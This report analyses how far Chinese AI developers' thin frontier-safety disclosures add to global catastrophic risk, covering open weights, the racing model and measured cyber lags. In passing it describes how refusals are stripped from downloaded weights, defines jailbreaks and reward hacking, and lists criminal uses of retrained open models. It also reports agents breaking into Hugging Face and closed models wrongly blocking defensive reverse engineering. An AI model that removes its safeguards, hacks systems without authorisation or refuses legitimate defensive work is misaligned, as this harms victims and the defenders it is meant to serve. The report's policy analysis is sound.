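# How much Chinese AI developers' limited frontier-safety work matters for global catastrophic risk

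## What Chinese developers do and do not do about frontier risk

Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable AI models and release many of them as free downloads. They publish little about whether those models could help someone cause a catastrophe. People disagree about how much this matters outside China.

Global catastrophic risk is the chance of worldwide harm, such as an engineered pandemic, the collapse of critical infrastructure, or people losing control of AI systems. Frontier-safety work is a developer's work to address that risk in its strongest models. It covers tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards against misuse, alignment research (getting a model to pursue the ends its developer intends), security against theft, and published policies. The frontier is the level of capability that the most capable existing models have reached at a given time. According to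 AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, American companies still have the most capable models, which are mostly closed, while many of the best Chinese models are open.

### The companies

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, is the best known abroad. Its R1 model of January 2025 alarmed investors and led the American chip maker Nvidia to suffer the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. High-Flyer, a quantitative trading firm, owns and funds DeepSeek. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, was developing its Qwen models well before R1, and programmers around the world use them. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. It released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and within a day the model replaced Fable 5, then the American company Anthropic's most advanced model, at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for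 front-end coding. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that no Chinese model had led that leaderboard before. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM series, and MiniMax is a smaller Shanghai firm. The other developers are Tencent, which owns WeChat, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

All seven have released open weights for at least some models. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax became known for their open releases, while Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance open some models and offer others only as a service. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* found that nearly every notable Chinese model of 2025 was released openly, and that Chinese engineers and executives attribute this to DeepSeek's example.

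### What survives once the weights are public

A language model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during training. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so others can download, modify and run it, and nobody can recall the copies. The training data may still be private, as Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* points out.

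Developers now tend to combine several safeguards, meaning measures against misuse of a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this strategy defence in depth. During training, developers teach the model to refuse certain requests. At deployment, they can filter inputs and outputs or restrict who gets access, and afterwards they can monitor for abuse and ban accounts. The safeguards added after training matter because of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help it was trained to refuse.

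Developers run filters, monitoring and bans on their own machines, so these safeguards don't cover downloaded copies of a model. A downloaded copy still refuses some requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals out, which Shakeel Hashim called trivial in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. He cited the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. People discovered only after its release that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and copies kept circulating after its withdrawal.

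Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model could give serious help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons, or could escape human control. Testers also look for misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals or uses methods its developer or user did not intend. A common minor example is reward hacking, where a model gets a high score on a task by breaking the task's rules or defeating its purpose. Misalignment is a greater concern with agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision.

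The evidence sheets of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly scorecard from an independent non-profit, give a good example of such testing. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts test whether its model Claude Opus 4.7 would help with known weapons. It also set the model long virology tasks and checked whether it could evade the screening that companies apply to orders for synthetic DNA. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a simulated attack on a corporate network. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has tested models for OpenAI. Anthropic's biological tests included "helpful-only" versions of the model, which lack the trained refusals. For an open-weight model, this is the most important detail, because a determined user can download the model and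 make roughly the same kind of version.

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. For an open-weight developer, the tests and the policy matter mainly for deciding whether to publish the weights. Defenders can still learn from a bad result that arrives after publication, but the developer can no longer withhold the weights.

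Defenders may have had some notice by then from other companies' models. The capability lag is the time between a leading model reaching a level of performance and another developer's model matching it. If the leading model is restricted, the preparation window is the time until the same dangerous capability appears in an open-weight release. Defenders can use that time to patch software or tighten controls.

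### What the companies publish

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, published a review of safety disclosures for 857 models that nine Chinese companies (the seven above, plus Baidu and StepFun) had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express reported that 31 of the releases, or 3.6%, had a published safety result that a reader could match to a specific model. For nine of them, or 1.1% of all releases, the result was available by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, and press accounts do not explain the remaining 13.

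Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes how researchers assembled 741 product models and 116 research models, recorded each one's date, licence and availability of weights, and searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for disclosures. A disclosure had to contain a figure or a substantive finding. General assurances did not count, including DeepSeek's public statement that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks on its models. The researchers also did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions.

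This last rule lowers the percentage. A company that tests its flagship and then releases seven smaller versions scores one in eight. Many of the 857 must also be old or small models that nobody would expect to be tested for bioweapons risk. But a toxicity score or a privacy test was enough to qualify, and neither measures catastrophic risk. The 3.6% is therefore a poor guide to frontier-safety work and could be too low or too high. SemiAnalysis also warned against ranking companies by their percentages, because companies name versions and sizes differently.

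The same review also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests across cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This narrower finding is stronger evidence because model sizes and naming habits cannot explain it.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or system cards for some of their major launches, but the share of all American releases since 2021 that would pass the same test is unknown.

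The Future of Life Institute compares developers in the two countries. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then used this evidence to grade the companies on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. The table gives the overall scores and the grades in the three areas closest to catastrophic risk.

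| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | F |
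| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Every American company outscored every Chinese one on risk assessment and safety frameworks. All five American companies had published a frontier safety policy, and none of the three Chinese companies had. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu had signed a voluntary pledge in December 2024 that proposed a testing system for model development, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). Overall, xAI, the American company behind the Grok models, scored below two of the three Chinese firms, which supports the Institute's conclusion that inadequate safety is a global problem and not a regional one. But the overall score also covers privacy, watermarking, whistleblowing and harms to present users, where xAI did badly.

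The Institute's staff found no mention of testing DeepSeek V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max for biological, chemical or cyber risk, for automated AI research, or for scheming. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a public benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in real software, but the Institute judged this unrelated to risk assessment. None of the nine companies had run a human trial on its current flagship to measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model beyond what other available tools would give.

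The Index leaves out Moonshot, MiniMax, Tencent and ByteDance, and its evidence cutoff was six weeks before Kimi K3's release. It also relies mainly on public documents, so a company that tests its models without disclosing it looks the same as one that does not test. Z.ai answered the Institute's questionnaire, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

A few small signs suggest that Chinese developers do some safety work behind the scenes. The Institute credited Z.ai with some safety research built into its products, and Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendencies toward misalignment. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* reports that a researcher who trains agents at one of the labs said their team took some of its cues on safety from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI agents. Hashim found no safety evaluations in the documentation for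 DeepSeek V3.2, released in December 2025, but acknowledged that the company might have run some without publishing them.

Chinese bodies other than the developers also test models. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models in a roughly 100-page study, and its findings were much like those of Western laboratories, according to Import AI's *LLM bias; China cares about the same safety risks as us*. CAICT, a state-affiliated research institute, evaluated 15 models from three Chinese companies in July 2025. Its tests have identified high risks, but it has anonymised most of the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so users cannot tell which models pose those risks. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) judged in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that China's official counterpart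 to UK AISI existed mainly to represent China abroad and did not appear set up to test frontier models itself.

It is well established that Chinese developers publish far less frontier-safety work than the leading American companies. They probably also do less of it, but nobody outside the companies can say how much less.

### Content control is a different kind of safety

Chinese developers do a great deal of testing that is labelled as safety work. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and most regulatory requirements for *anquan* concern what a model may say.

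The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) is formally a recommended standard, but companies use its methods to meet binding duties. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax helped draft it. It lists 31 risks. Eight are classed as violations of socialist core values, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, pornography and the promotion of terrorism. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are harms to other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate answers and unreliable answers in sensitive services like medical information. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said that some of the risks in a predecessor of the standard are recognised internationally, while others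 are specific to China's tightly censored internet.

None of the standard's 31 items mentions cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, so a developer could fully meet the standard without learning whether its model can help someone make a pathogen.

The procedure also differs from that of a dangerous-capability test. A provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refreshes it monthly, and samples the model's answers, at least 90% of which must be free of every listed risk. It also keeps 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, the latter including questions on China's political system, history and culture. These tests measure how a model behaves towards ordinary users of a public service. A 90% pass mark may be reasonable for that purpose, but it would be unsuitable for help with a pathogen, because an attacker can ask again. A dangerous-capability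 test measures the most a model can do for a malicious user once its refusals have been removed.

The distinction matters more for open weights because the standard applies to providers of services to the public, not to someone who runs a downloaded copy on a private machine. That person can also remove the refusals that content testing checks. The Future of Life Institute found that no binding national rule in China explicitly addressed catastrophic risk or set out how to assess it, although official guidance names several of the dangers.

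How much this missing work adds to global catastrophic risk depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes mainly from the most capable models, Chinese practice may matter little as long as American companies stay ahead. If it comes from models that anyone can download and alter, or from rivals cutting corners to keep pace with one another, Chinese practice could matter a great deal.

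## Three arguments about where the risk comes from

Some people think the main danger comes from the most capable models, others from open models, and others from racing between developers. All three views could be partly right, but better safety work at Z.ai or DeepSeek would achieve something different under each.

### The leader meets new dangers first

People who think the leader sets the risk reason roughly as follows:

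1. Dangerous capabilities appear first in the most capable model.
2. The leader's handling of that model largely decides whether those capabilities cause a catastrophe.
3. By the time a follower catches up, defenders know the danger and have prepared for it.

It follows that a follower's safety work has little effect on global risk.

Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, told reporters in Shanghai in September 2026 that American developers may perceive a type of risk that developers in China cannot. He said the Americans have "massive computing power" and that maybe only they know what level their models have reached. According to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, he concluded that Chinese developers might need to "speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too, though he also called for a balance between development and risk management. *‘Speed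 up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab also thinks people at American labs may see more dangerous things, because progress there is faster and closer to the frontier.

Xu was talking about what Chinese developers can perceive. They might perceive little danger because their models are too weak to be dangerous, or because they aren't looking for it. The second explanation is plausible, given how few dangerous-capability tests they publish.

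His advice to speed up also doesn't easily follow from his premise. If dangers begin at a certain level of capability, going faster brings them sooner and leaves less time to prepare. Catherine Thorbecke argued similarly in a Bloomberg column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (The Korea Times). She called acceleration the wrong answer for both countries and argued that if Chinese systems are only months behind, worrying incidents there are probably a matter of time. Huawei also has an interest in acceleration, since it is the main domestic supplier of the computing equipment that Chinese developers train on. But suspicion of calls to slow down extends well beyond Huawei. Hall, Pan and Baptista reported in *L'IA chinoise n'est pas assez performante pour détecter les risques* that Chinese researchers and state media see American calls for restraint as a way to preserve the American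 lead.

There is good evidence from cybersecurity that dangerous capabilities appear first in the most capable models. In every round of UK AISI's testing since 2023, the top performers have been closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* attributes some of the largest jumps AISI has observed to two American models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

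A developer behind the frontier can still be surprised by its own model. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further on a larger set of practice tasks. It wanted the model to find software vulnerabilities, but according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model also became much better at turning them into working attacks, which Z.ai had not intended. Its score on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on hardened software, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. American models had already scored higher, so the danger wasn't new, but Z.ai could not have learned from American experience alone that its own model had reached this level.

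The leader's handling of its models matters more for some kinds of catastrophe than for others. If the danger is that a very capable model escapes human control for good, the first model able to do so might decide the outcome before a follower builds one. Even here, a leader that keeps control of its model protects the world from the follower's only if the follower adopts methods that work as well. Misuse can happen repeatedly. If Anthropic stops someone from using its model to attack a power grid, that person can try again with another company's model six months later. The argument is therefore much weaker for misuse, unless defenders have prepared by then.

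### A weaker model in many hands

The argument from spread concentrates on misuse:

1. A model can be capable enough to help with serious harm without being the most capable in the world.
2. The developer of a closed model can block and monitor its users, while anyone can strip the safeguards from an open one.
3. Attackers will use whichever model gives them the most help for the least trouble and exposure.

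It follows that a capable open model can add more risk than a stronger closed one.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety non-profit, said of its GLM-5.2 evaluation that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open models it had evaluated, though jailbreak resistance matters little for self-hosted copies.

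The weaker model could do more damage if the stronger one has effective safeguards. To use invented numbers, suppose that attackers make 1,000 attempts with a closed model and 1,000 with an open one. The closed model's safeguards stop 95% of attempts, and 40% of the remaining 50 succeed, for a total of 20 successes. Only 20% of attempts with the open model succeed, but nothing stops anyone from using it, so there are 200 successes. The result depends as much on how often safeguards work as on how capable the models are.

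*GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, by Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, gives the most detailed account of why attackers would prefer an open model. According to Saxe, until June 2026 attackers who wanted to use the best agents had to keep fake accounts alive at American companies and get past the models' refusals. Even when this worked, the companies kept logs, and a company that later discovered the misuse could expose the attackers' methods, goals and targets to defenders. Saxe thinks this risk did a good deal to limit attackers' use of agents.

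GLM-5.2 removed the dilemma, in his view. He considers it the first open-weight model that programmers widely accepted as able to carry out long tasks by itself. Someone could retrain it to agree to any request and run it on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips in a warehouse, where no company would see what it did. Saxe expects criminals to set up hidden services that rent out such models, much as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. He lists several uses:

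- running a break-in from first access to the spread across a victim's network, with a person checking in now and then
- writing the malicious software and the infrastructure that controls it
- finding unknown vulnerabilities and building reliable attacks on them
- keeping up long romance and investment scams in fluent language

Saxe thinks government efforts to suppress open models are hopeless. He wants defenders to get the best AI first, including restricted models such as Mythos, even if some attackers also gain access. People who agree that spread determines the risk can therefore still disagree about whether more testing by Z.ai is a good remedy.

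His account of the dilemma relies on his inference that attackers used agents less than he would have expected partly because they feared being logged. A commenter on his post, who found DeepSeek's earlier V4 models very powerful for text-based work, was surprised that malicious users had not adopted them and suggested that large models are still hard to set up. If that is right, a lack of skill and hardware also held attackers back, and running models privately removes only one of several obstacles.

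A more basic objection is that some attacks may be beyond the weaker model altogether. Its success rate in the calculation above would then be zero instead of 20%, and the number of people with a copy would make no difference. CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found that it could not run code of its choosing on the target, the most severe outcome, in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the most capable closed models did so in 20 tasks on average with their safeguards off. This result favours the view that risk stays with the leader. It may soon be out of date, because in August Z.ai reported a considerably higher overall ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 than for Kimi K3.

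In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian (2026), attacks the contrast between open and closed models. He points out that a company can revoke access only for its own customers, and says that the people whom critics of open models fear were never customers. But at least some of them were customers of Anthropic. The company found that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned and reported accounts. It could do so partly because it oversees the system Claude runs on, as CBS News explains in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Krikorian's point does hold for attackers who have already moved to open models.

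Defenders use open models too. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used open models, including GLM-5.2, to help investigate because leading closed models had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then fend off millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster. He told a reporter that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

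Both sides of this dispute also have commercial interests. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to the launch of GLM-5.3 by warning that open models with such cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute thinks many American worries about safety are sincere, but he told Tom's Hardware (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*) that companies such as OpenAI are also vulnerable to cheaper alternatives. On the other side, Nvidia and Microsoft, which signed a letter in defence of open models, sell the computing power on which people run them.

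### How long defenders have to prepare

The arguments from leadership and from spread both concern whether defenders are ready when an open model catches up. For example, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a restricted model with unusual cyber skills, on 7 April 2026. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for further safety work. The weights were available for download from 28 August (KIberblick, *GLM-5.3*, 2026).

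If we assume GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview, the preparation window lasted 143 days. It would have lasted 129 if Z.ai had not decided to wait. The table shows how long attackers could then have the capability before the defences are finished.

| Time defenders need | Exposure after release on 28 August | Exposure if Z.ai had not waited |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | None, with 23 days to spare | None, with 9 days to spare |
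| 180 days | 37 days | 51 days |
| 365 days | 222 days | 236 days |

For defenders who need 180 days, the wait removes just over a quarter of the exposure, and for those who need 365 days, it removes 6%. It prevents exposure altogether only for defenders who need between 129 and 143 days. No single row applies to every defender, because a cloud company that can patch its own servers overnight and a hospital with old equipment need different amounts of time.

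The example's weak point is its assumption that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on the vulnerability-finding benchmark CyberGym, against 83.8% for the later Mythos 5, but on ExploitBench it scored 54.4% against 78.0%. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, places GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier, before Mythos Preview existed. If an open model takes that long to match Mythos Preview, it will do so between early October and early November 2026. The window would then be 183 to 214 days, which is enough for a defender who needs 180 days but would leave one who needs a year exposed for five to six months. The example's 143-day window is therefore a reasonable estimate for finding vulnerabilities but probably too low for exploiting them.

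The window may also be less useful to defenders than one would expect from its length. AISI describes it as time for defenders who have access to the most capable closed systems, and Saxe complains that most defenders had no access to Mythos. Those without access start preparing only when someone else finds the vulnerabilities and issues patches. But attackers don't all start on the day of release either. KIberblick puts the minimum for running GLM-5.3 at 217 GB and calls the hardware barrier brutal, which will delay a lone criminal more than a government.

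### A close follower and a hurried leader

The third argument concerns the leader's own behaviour:

1. Precautions take time, so a developer can go faster by taking fewer of them.
2. The leader cares a great deal about staying ahead.
3. The closer the follower, the more likely it is that a given delay will cost the leader its place.

It follows that Chinese developers can raise global risk by being close behind, even if nobody ever misuses a Chinese model.

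In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned this idea into a mathematical game. They assume that the first true AI will be extremely powerful, and several teams compete to build it. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

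A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team builds a working AI first, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The number *μ* sets how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When *μ* is large, teams tend to be far apart in ability and gain little by cutting corners.

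The authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. They do this for teams that know nobody's capability, for teams that know only their own, and for teams that know everybody's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
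| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 42% | 42% |

Disaster becomes less likely when capability matters more and when the teams dislike each other less. It is least likely when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a result that surprised the researchers. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take more risks.

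When everyone's capability is known, a larger lead lets the leader be more cautious. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and has safety level *s*, which is also its probability of success if it wins. If the follower holds back, the leader wins and the follower's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, the follower must set its safety more than Δ below the leader's, so its own chance of success would be at best about *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which means that *s* must be greater than Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, without tempting the follower to gamble for the win.

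With full enmity, a lead of 0.25 allows the leader a safety level of only 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. The chance falls to 50% with a lead of 0.5 and to zero with a lead of 1. Halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead.

A lead of 1 in the model equals the ground a team could gain by abandoning every precaution. Suppose that doing so would save a developer a year. A six-month lead then counts as 0.5, and under full enmity the leader takes half the possible precautions. If complete safety takes only three months, the same six-month lead counts as 2, and the leader can take every precaution and still stay ahead. The danger of a short lead in the model therefore depends on how long safety takes.

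Two further results bear on Chinese developers. First, when all capabilities are known, the follower never wins, so its own precautions never directly affect the risk. The leader hurries because the follower could overtake it. Second, if the follower were bound to full precautions, the leader could take full precautions too and still win. Better safety work in China would therefore help here only if it visibly committed a developer to going slower, which a company's private tests would not do.

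In the model, the leader's caution also depends only on its lead over the second-place team. If the top two teams are both American, a Chinese developer in third place has no effect on the leader's caution. This was roughly the situation in August 2026 on Artificial Analysis's widely used index of general ability. Claude Opus 5 scored 63, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 61, and the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored 60. But the Chinese models were only one point behind second place, and American companies may worry more about a Chinese rival than about each other. The model can't represent that difference because it sets enmity to be the same between every pair of teams.

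The model makes several other important simplifications. It assumes one race with one finish, whereas companies release new models every few months and can change course in between. It also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, which excludes everything that Papadatos and Saxe worry about. Finally, it assumes that every precaution slows a team down. Commenters in *ai arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, objected that teams need some safety for their systems to work in the real world, and one suggested adding a government regulator. If customers refuse to buy unreliable agents, some safety work pays for itself and the race is less severe than the formulas imply. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that teams may have only fuzzy information, may dislike some rivals more than others, and may adjust to one another gradually. The model is useful for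 its reasoning about which conditions make a leader careful, but its percentages are not forecasts.

### Does a short lead make the risks nearly equal?

A researcher who has written about Chinese AI regulation is "nearly as worried" about catastrophic risk from Chinese AI as from American AI. The researcher thinks the American lead is a year at most and will probably narrow, so Chinese models will soon have whatever dangerous capabilities American models have now. Unlike the racing argument, this one doesn't require any American company to hurry.

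A short lead shows that the two risks will arrive close together, but not that they are of similar size. Suppose an American model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe when it reaches some dangerous level, and a Chinese model has the same chance when it gets there, provided the world has survived the first. The Chinese model then adds 9 percentage points, and "nearly as worried" is right. If defenders use the time in between to halve the Chinese model's risk, it adds 4.5 points. If the lack of safeguards doubles that risk, it adds 18 points, more than the American model's 10.

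The length of the lead matters here only because of what defenders can do in that time. A year may be plenty for patching software but far too little for expanding vaccine production. The researcher would also worry somewhat less if Chinese companies tested their models and followed published safety policies as American ones do, so the judgement depends partly on the missing safety work, not just the lead. The researcher's position is defensible for someone who expects defenders to waste the time they have. Someone who expects them to use it well should worry less about the follower, unless the follower's weaker safeguards cancel out what the defenders gain.

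### Observations that would favour each argument

The argument that the leader matters would be stronger if new kinds of harm began with the most capable models and faded before open models caught up. Serious accidents and new forms of attack would involve leading American systems first, and the vulnerabilities would be patched by the time attackers tried an open model of the same level. The argument would also be stronger if Chinese developers had tested thoroughly for these dangers and found little. At present, their silence could mean either that their models are weak or that they haven't run the tests.

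Spread would look more important if attackers moved from American services to private copies of open models soon after a capable release, and if successful attacks then increased. Experiments could also support this argument by showing that an open model with its refusals removed lets people do something dangerous that they could not do with other tools. Private use leaves no logs with any company, so a lack of recorded attacks is weaker evidence of safety for an open model than for a closed one. Investigators would have to rely on traces on victims' systems or on equipment seized from attackers.

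To support the racing argument, researchers would need to find that American companies shorten their tests or release models sooner when a Chinese model comes close, and take more care when their lead grows. Internal documents that gave Chinese competition as the reason would be better evidence than timing, because companies also respond to investors and to each other. If OpenAI hurries as much in response to Anthropic as to Moonshot, the race is real but Chinese developers add little to it.

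## Measurements of how far Chinese models trail

The arguments from leadership, spread and racing all depend on how closely Chinese models follow American ones. Researchers usually measure this gap in months. They choose a set of tasks, score many models on it, find the older leading model that a new Chinese model matches, and count the months between the two releases.

### How test scores become months

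In May 2026 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that explains each step. Its staff used the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. They combined the scores with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Models take the place of students, and tasks the place of exam questions. Each model has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model completes the task is

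*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(*δ* − *θ*))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, weighting the five subjects equally.

CAISI scores models on a scale where every 400 extra points multiply the odds of completing a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro completes half the time, Opus 4.6 would have a 76% chance of success and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance. CAISI put V4 Pro's lag at about eight months because it performed much like GPT-5, which was that much older.

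Top models come out at irregular intervals, so the nearest match can be rough. CAISI therefore also draws a trend line through each country's successive leading models, and the American line runs roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one. The method also treats ability as a single quantity, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a middling score that doesn't accurately describe its ability in either.

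### General ability

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw any results, and two of them used non-public tasks. One of these was PortBench, where a model rewrites a program in a different programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% on it, and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The two models scored within three points of each other on each of three public sets of competition math problems.

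Kimi K2 Thinking, the strongest Chinese model of November 2025, showed the same pattern. CAISI found that it beat GPT-5 on one set of competition problems, by 93.1% to 91.8%, but scored 40.0% to GPT-5's 73.5% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 80.1% for Mythos Preview.

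The drop in the estimated lag from eight months to six is weak evidence that China was catching up. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 was at most about two points better than V4 Pro on each of the seven non-cyber tests, and slightly worse on two. CAISI had also dropped the abstract-reasoning puzzles, on which V4 Pro had scored 46% against GPT-5.5's 79%, and this could account for some of the apparent gain.

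Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. It once put the average lag of leading open models at three months, and now puts it at four for the period since January 2026. These averages cover open models from every country. Epoch AI also measures the later gap as 8 index points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took roughly eight months to cover that distance, so a developer four months behind can't necessarily catch up in four months.

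### Cyberattack skills

AISI published its first analysis of the gap in cyber skills in July 2026, using two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 short tasks, such as taking a program apart to see how it works or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen could be done by someone with a technical background and little security experience, and eight required more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

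The second test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of cyber ability.

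AISI's headline range of four to seven months combines GLM-5.2's results on two kinds of test, short tasks and simulated networks, and is not a margin of error. AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has only a few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI had previously measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

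CAISI used different tests and also found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills matched those of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. The research group Lyptus, whose work The Decoder reported, estimated how long a human would need for each of 291 hacking tasks and then how long a task each model could manage. Open models trailed closed ones by 5.7 months. The length of task that models could manage had also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the best open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones.

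### The joint test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, before Moonshot released its weights. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

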